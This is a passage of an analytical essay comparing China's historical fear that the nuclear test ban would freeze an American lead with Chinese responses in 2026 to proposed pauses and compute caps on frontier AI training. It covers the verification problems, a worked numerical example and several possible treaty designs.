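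Matthew Kroenig, of the Atlantic Council in Washington, told CNN that a country truly worried about being behind should welcome limits on its rivals. He concluded that China wants a superpower's arsenal and does not intend to bargain it away. Whether limits would help China depends on where they are set. An equal ceiling for all three would leave China room to grow, while a halt at present numbers would keep it far behind. Only the halt would be a freeze in the sense Chinese scientists meant in 1993. Kroenig's objection is therefore a good one against refusing all talks, as China has done so far.

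Of the proposed explanations, the one that best fits the record is that China has been waiting for the United States to ratify. China's wish to keep the option of testing and its distrust of inspections made waiting easier, and at least the distrust is documented from 1996. There is good evidence that the fear that the ban would freeze an American lead shaped what China asked for in Geneva, but little evidence that it kept China from ratifying.

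### Would new tests help China most?

American specialists who oppose a return to testing, among them Rodgers and Bermudez, now use China's 1993 argument as a reason for the United States not to test. Experts told Losey (2025), in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US*, that if the United States tested, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge.

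Whether the ban freezes an American lead depends on how much each country would learn from another explosion. A new American test would add little to a very long record, while a new Chinese test would give physicists there fresh data to check simulation codes that they now have few ways to verify. They would use modern sensors and some of the world's fastest computers to do so. China's progress in computing has probably made each new explosion more valuable to it than one would have been in 1993, because its scientists could learn far more from the measurements.

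Alam and Singh describe what China might want to learn from more tests. In the last two years before it signed the treaty, China concentrated on warheads of about 50 to 90 kilotons, and it may have run out of time. They also cite fallout from a 1976 Chinese test, which indicated that the weapon's primary used about seven kilograms of plutonium, against an American average of four. That test is 50 years old, so it is weak evidence about the compact warheads of the 1990s. If Zhang is right that China has little left to gain from testing, both the Chinese complaint of 1993 and the American warning of 2025 are now much weaker.

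Schneider, who favours American tests, argues that China already tests in secret, so only the United States is holding back. But China would learn less from an explosion small enough to hide than from a full test, and if the United States resumed testing, China would be free to carry out full tests.

Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, made a different case at a New York conference on 18 November 2026. According to Townhall's *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear Weapons Again* (2026), he argued that the United States no longer knows how modern electronics would survive a nuclear explosion, because its models date from when transistors were thousands of times larger. The specialists' warning does not directly address this, since the American test record is least useful for equipment that did not exist in 1992. But Luckey overstated the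 history when he said that almost every test from the 1960s to the early 1990s exposed rows of trucks, washing machines and hospital equipment. Most were trials of weapons, and all American tests after 1963 were underground. Machines that produce intense bursts of radiation can also test part of this without a nuclear explosion.

India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested far less often than China, so they would learn more from another explosion. If testing resumed, China would catch up a little with the United States, but India might catch up with China. That risk, which Paine raised in Beijing in 1993, is a good reason for China to keep its moratorium, whatever its weapons designers would like to learn. It would still be a good reason if the United States tested first, though it would then be harder to act on.

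By late November 2026, the United States, Russia and China had not announced any nuclear test explosions. Kimball said in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (September 2026) that the Trump administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing, but that he believed it was still exploring how to do so. He wants the nuclear powers to adopt a 2023 proposal by Jill Hruby, who then ran NNSA. The United States, Russia and China would let each other's scientists bring radiation detectors to subcritical experiments and confirm that no chain reaction took place.

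Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the international organisations in Vienna, said in mid-November that Moscow was keeping its moratorium but would respond if the United States tested. He also said Washington had offered no proof of its accusations against Russia or China, according to the Vedomosti article *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США* (2026) ("Russia's Envoy Threatens a Response if the United States Resumes Nuclear Tests").

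## 2023 to 2026: the same fear about limits on AI training

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit group, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more advanced than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Training is the computation in which a model learns from text and other data, and larger computations have generally produced more capable models. More than 30,000 people have signed the letter. Some campaigners want a lasting limit, called a training compute cap, on the computation that anyone may use to train one model.

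A cap on AI training would work somewhat like a test ban. It would stop the largest single step in development but allow smaller experiments, research on methods and the use of existing models. A country that was behind when the cap began might fear, as Chinese weapon scientists did in 1993, that it would stay behind.

The 2023 letter gave China little cause for that fear. No Chinese laboratory had a model as good as GPT-4 at the time, so the pause would have stopped OpenAI and perhaps one or two American rivals while Chinese laboratories caught up. Some American critics of the letter objected to it for that reason. The complaint that a slowdown would protect an American lead became prominent in China in 2026, when the calls for restraint came from the leading American companies.

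### Chinese replies to the calls for a slowdown

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, called for a way for leading laboratories in several countries to slow down or pause together, provided each could check that the others had stopped. Five researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai thought a pause would be almost impossible to verify. Their paper, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), also reported the view that the immediate effect of a pause would be to raise barriers to new companies and prolong Anthropic's advantage. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public three days before its proposal, and the researchers suspected that the filing was connected to the timing.

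That is the freeze argument applied to companies instead of states, and the Fudan researchers took much of it from Americans. Holger Mueller, a technology analyst, asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition to protect its position. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused the company of trying to suppress cheaper rivals.

The dispute became international on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow development of its most advanced models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it. Amodei wrote that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, but also that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

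He wanted democracies to keep their lead while they slowed down. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He also wanted to stop companies in authoritarian countries from training their models on the answers of American models without permission, known as distillation, and to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to the Taiwanese report *狠踩大陸AI發展？科技巨頭拋「AI減速論」 環球時報指是冷戰劇本* (聯合新聞網), his reason was that if democracies held back and China secretly did not, China might gain enough power from AI to dominate the world.

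Global Times, a state-run newspaper, answered the next day with an editorial calling the plan a "Cold War playbook". According to the summary in HK01's *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展 環時：美國「科技右翼」端出冷戰劇本*, the editors objected mainly to the order of the steps, in which the United States would first cut off China's supplies to widen the gap and only then negotiate a joint slowdown. They accepted that AI poses serious risks to everyone but thought it delusional to try to contain China while discussing global safety. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance. Chen Yixin, a senior security official, accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere.

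Hu Xijin (2026), a former editor of Global Times, gave the fullest version of this fear in *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* ("Hu Xijin: Amodei Wants to Make a Frontier Slowdown into a Cage for China's AI"). He believed that Amodei sincerely wanted to reduce the danger, and said he respected Chinese friends in technology who agreed with the idea. But he thought Amodei was also targeting China's cheap and widely used models.

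In 1993 Chen Xueyin could only warn that someone might use a test ban to preserve superiority. Amodei openly made keeping the lead a condition of slowing down, so his Chinese critics had to infer less about his motives. But he runs a company and was not speaking for the United States. Two days after the essay appeared, Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China move ahead.

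The Chinese critics objected mainly to the controls Amodei attached to the slowdown, and their case against a slowdown alone is much weaker. Hu claimed that Chinese models are as good as the best American ones, or "only three to six months" behind, although China has far less computing power. If he is right, a limit on computing power would hold back the Americans more than the Chinese. Hu says he is no AI expert, and the estimate suits his argument. But a reader who accepts it has reason to fear the chip controls and little reason to fear such a limit.

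### Who compares AI with the bomb

Anthropic cited the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, not a test ban, to show that rivals can verify an agreement.

In China, two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University come closest to raising the test ban. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) warn in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting Past the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy") that comparing AI with nuclear technology may remind governments how the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted nuclear testing by latecomers, and so give them more reason to race ahead before the rules on AI settle.

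The treaty they name is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, not the test ban. It recognises China as a nuclear power because China exploded a device in 1964, before the treaty's 1967 cutoff. But the reasoning is close to that of Deng Jiaxian and Yu Min in 1986, who wanted China to finish its tests before a ban arrived. A state that expects a limit soon has a reason to hurry, even if it would otherwise have been content to go slowly.

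Su and Jia give this point one sentence in a long article written mainly to discourage the nuclear comparison. They think AI resembles solar power more than nuclear power, because it spreads easily and nobody can control it from one centre. They also suspect that American hawks choose Cold War comparisons to win support for a harder policy towards China. Readers could likewise suspect a Chinese writer of choosing the test ban comparison for political reasons.

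None of the Chinese statements described above mentions the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The comparison between the treaty and a cap on AI training is therefore an outside analyst's, and it has to be judged on its merits because there is no evidence that Chinese officials think about AI in these terms.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from advanced AI and the need for international coordination. In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States.

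Ten days after the Foreign Ministry's complaint, China's commerce ministry announced that the Chinese and US governments had held their first dialogue on AI, as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's visit to the United States that week, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Nothing announced so far would limit training, so Beijing's willingness to talk is not evidence of how it would respond to a proposed cap.

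### Comparing the parts

A test explosion gives designers a measurement, but they still have to build the warheads, and they can build as many as they have material for. A large training run produces the model itself, which the laboratory can copy at almost no cost. A cap on training would therefore stop both the development and the production of new top models, though laboratories could keep using the old ones.

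The Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race* explains that limits on arsenals restrict the quantity of weapons, while limits on testing restrict their quality. A cap on AI training sets a quantity but is meant to restrict the quality of models. It would not limit how many copies of a model a country runs.

The leader's stored advantage is also harder to keep secret in AI than in nuclear weapons. American weapons laboratories keep secret the records of 1,054 test explosions, which no rival can reconstruct from outside. The leading AI companies hold trained models, private data from their customers, and records of what failed, and they reveal some of this whenever they sell access. A rival can send a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, whereas a country can threaten others with a warhead without revealing how it works.

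Stolen model weights would also be more useful than a stolen weapon simulation code, because the weights would work at once on suitable chips, while the code is of limited use without the test records that support it.

Washington has been trying to stop these leaks. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes a White House memorandum against distillation, bills in both houses of Congress, and a joint effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If these measures worked, America's trained models would become more like its archive of nuclear test data, and China would have more reason to fear that limits on training would freeze an American lead.

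The third part of the comparison is the work that a limit leaves legal. For warheads this was mainly simulation, laboratory experiments and inspection. For AI it would be research on better algorithms, small training runs, and computing power for running existing models.

The research allowed under a cap on AI training is probably more useful than the research allowed under the test ban. A weapon designer who improves a simulation code cannot check it by exploding a new warhead, but an AI researcher who finds a better method can try it in a small run and then in the largest run the cap allows, which fully tests the method at that size. A leading laboratory could therefore keep improving its models under a cap in a way that no weapons laboratory could improve a nuclear device after 1996.

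Existing models may speed up that research too. The Fudan researchers cite Anthropic's figures that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, and that its engineers were adopting about eight times as much code each quarter as in 2024. They also point out that lines of code are a poor measure of productivity. But if better models do speed up research more, the laboratory that was ahead when the cap began would improve faster afterwards and widen its lead.

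The claim that a limit favours the side with better computers is stronger for AI than it was for the test ban. American controls on computers probably denied Chinese weapon designers little that they needed, but there is no obvious point at which an AI laboratory has enough chips. Under a cap on single training runs, the country with more chips could still run more small experiments and more copies of its best model.

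China could also tolerate a lag in warhead design, because a country that plans only to retaliate does not need the best warhead. Nobody has shown that second-best AI would be enough in the same way, so a government might mind a frozen gap in AI more than one in warheads.

### A worked example

Suppose two laboratories start level under the same cap. The rates here are invented, and the real ones are uncertain. The leader improves its algorithms threefold a year, so each year it gets as much from a training run as it would have got the year before from one three times the size. The follower improves its algorithms twofold a year. In a second version, the follower does no research and copies the leader's methods a year late.

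| Years under the cap | Leader | Follower, own research | Gap | Follower, copying | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 3.4 | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 243 | 32 | 7.6 | 81 | 3 |

Both laboratories obey the same limit, yet the leader is about 3.4 times ahead after three years and 7.6 times ahead after five. Copying stops the gap from growing. A sensible follower would rely on its own research in the first two years and on copying after that.

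The gap depends heavily on the delay before the follower copies. It settles at about 1.7 with a six-month delay and about 1.3 with a three-month delay. Hu's estimate of a three-to-six-month lag is for whole models, not algorithms, but if it also held for algorithms, the cap would preserve only a modest American lead.

A laboratory that gets three times as much from its computation does not have a model three times as good. Large runs may also reveal better methods, in which case a cap on them would slow both sides.

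Whether the cap has harmed the follower depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose that without a cap the leader made its largest training runs four times bigger each year and the follower made its own twice as big, with the same rates of research as before. After three years the leader would be 27 times ahead, compared with 3.4 times under the cap, so the cap would have helped the follower.

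If the follower can expand fourfold and the leader only twofold, the follower would be about 2.4 times ahead after three years without a cap. In that case, the cap has prevented the follower from taking the lead.

The freeze argument about AI depends heavily on whether the United States can keep its lead in computing power or China can overtake it. American chip controls suggest that the lead will hold, at least for now. Hu argues that American data centres are short of electricity and face local opposition, which suggests that China could overtake. A Chinese planner who expected to outbuild the United States within a decade would have a good reason to refuse a cap today and might want one later, when China was ahead.

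A similar comparison weakened the freeze argument in 1996, because without a test ban everyone would probably have tested. If China would fall further behind in an open race, it is better off with a limit that leaves it somewhat behind.

If governments want the cap to hold AI at a fixed level of danger, they would have to tighten it as algorithms improve. In the example, the leader can do 27 times as much with a permitted run after three years, so regulators would have to cut the cap to a third of its level each year to cancel the gain. The leader's largest permitted run could then do as much as at the start, but the follower's could do only about 30 per cent as much, because its algorithms improved by a factor of 8 while the cap fell by a factor of 27. The tightening cap does more for safety than a fixed one, but it is harder on the follower.

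### Where the comparison breaks down

AI methods spread through published papers, researchers who change jobs, and open models, whose weights anyone can use. Su and Jia emphasize this and cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released open models despite American chip controls. Nuclear weapon designers had no comparable way of sharing methods. The spread of methods is the strongest reason to doubt that a training cap would freeze anyone's position, but that reason would be weaker if leading laboratories stopped publishing or if American measures against distillation succeeded.

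AI training is much harder to detect than nuclear testing. *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) notes that the test ban's monitoring network detected all six North Korean tests. Anthropic conceded that AI training is "far easier to conceal than missile silos", according to a commentary from the National University of Singapore (NUS). The forum post *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* (2026) argues that a large training run may look like ordinary work in a data centre, and that a better algorithm leaves no physical trace. The post overstates the contrast by calling a hidden nuclear test nearly impossible, since the network can miss small explosions, but AI training is still harder to detect.

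When cheating is hard to detect, each side suspects the other. According to a July 2026 paper for NIPP, an American defence think tank, China wants arms control on AI because it is behind and means to cheat. A Chinese official could also suspect American companies of cheating, as they increasingly work on classified military networks that no foreigner could inspect. Under the test ban, a weaker state at least did not have to trust the stronger one about large explosions, because they could be detected.

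A cap on training runs can also restrict the leader first. The test ban set the limit at zero, so every state stopped at the level it had reached. A cap set at the size of the largest existing runs would stop the leader immediately and let everyone else catch up to that size, as the 2023 letter would have done. It would be closer to the limit on the size of tests that Liu Gongliang suggested in 1993, which suited China. A cap set well below what both countries have already done would not restrict the leader first, and would work much more like the test ban.

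### Designs meant to avoid a freeze

**Limits on algorithmic research.** In the worked example, the leader pulls away through research, so one answer is to restrict research as well. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft agreement that would do this. It would forbid some research on better training methods and ban training runs above a trillion trillion operations, a limit that laboratories in both countries had already exceeded.

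In Geneva, India and Indonesia wanted something similar for warheads, but most governments found the idea too intrusive. AI research would be even harder to check than laboratory work on warheads, because a researcher can carry a new method in her head. A ban would also cover work that makes models safer or merely cheaper to run.

Even a ban on AI research that everyone obeyed might not satisfy China. It would stop the United States from widening its lead, but it would also deprive China of its main way to catch up. On Hu's account, Chinese laboratories have kept close to the Americans with far fewer chips, presumably by using them more efficiently, so the ban would stop the work they do best. A complete halt to research would preserve any lead that existed when it began, so it would be fair only if the two sides were nearly level at that point.

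The countries leading in AI could offer others the use of their best models, or chips for medicine, science and industry, in return for accepting a cap on training. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's similar promise to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions was never carried out, but AI services would be worth far more to most countries than nuclear explosions for digging harbours.

The weakness is that the leader can take the benefits back. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both from everyone. Even a short interruption would alarm a government that had given up building such models. Access to a model also does not teach a country how to make one, and a country that can make its own will want more than access.

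China might prefer chips, since the controls on them are its main grievance. Some American supporters of the controls would give them up, but only as part of a treaty. They argue that Beijing will agree to a joint pause only while it is losing the race, so lifting the controls beforehand would remove its reason to sign. The Global Times editors regard making the chips conditional on a treaty as effectively blackmail. Both could be satisfied if the two sides moved together in small steps, with more chips released each time inspectors confirmed compliance with the cap. But chips sold for permitted work can also be used for forbidden training, so this arrangement would need better verification than anyone has yet demonstrated.

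The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. A treaty could likewise give countries that started late a higher limit on AI training, or more time before the limit applied to them.

There are two objections to giving countries that are behind a looser limit. American politicians have disliked such arrangements since at least 1997, when the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining a climate treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones, and they would like it even less if the country with the looser limit were China. The second objection is that if the danger comes from what a model can do, it doesn't matter who trained it, so a limit loose enough for a follower to catch up would also let it build whatever the treaty was meant to prevent.

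It is also unclear which countries count as latecomers. China trails the United States by months, by Hu's estimate, but is far ahead of India, Brazil and nearly every other country. If China claimed a higher limit because it started behind, India could ask for an even higher one, just as India could have cited China's 38 tests against China in 1993.

A one-year pause does much less to freeze a gap than an open-ended one. In the worked example, the gap has grown by only half after the first year. The 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months and set no end date. The NUS commentary criticises Anthropic's 2026 proposal for not saying what would start a pause, what would lift it and who would decide. Those answers matter more to a late developer than to the leader, because the leader can wait without much harm. But a date fixed in advance may arrive before anyone has made the models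 safer, and laboratories could spend the pause collecting chips and preparing larger runs for when it ends.
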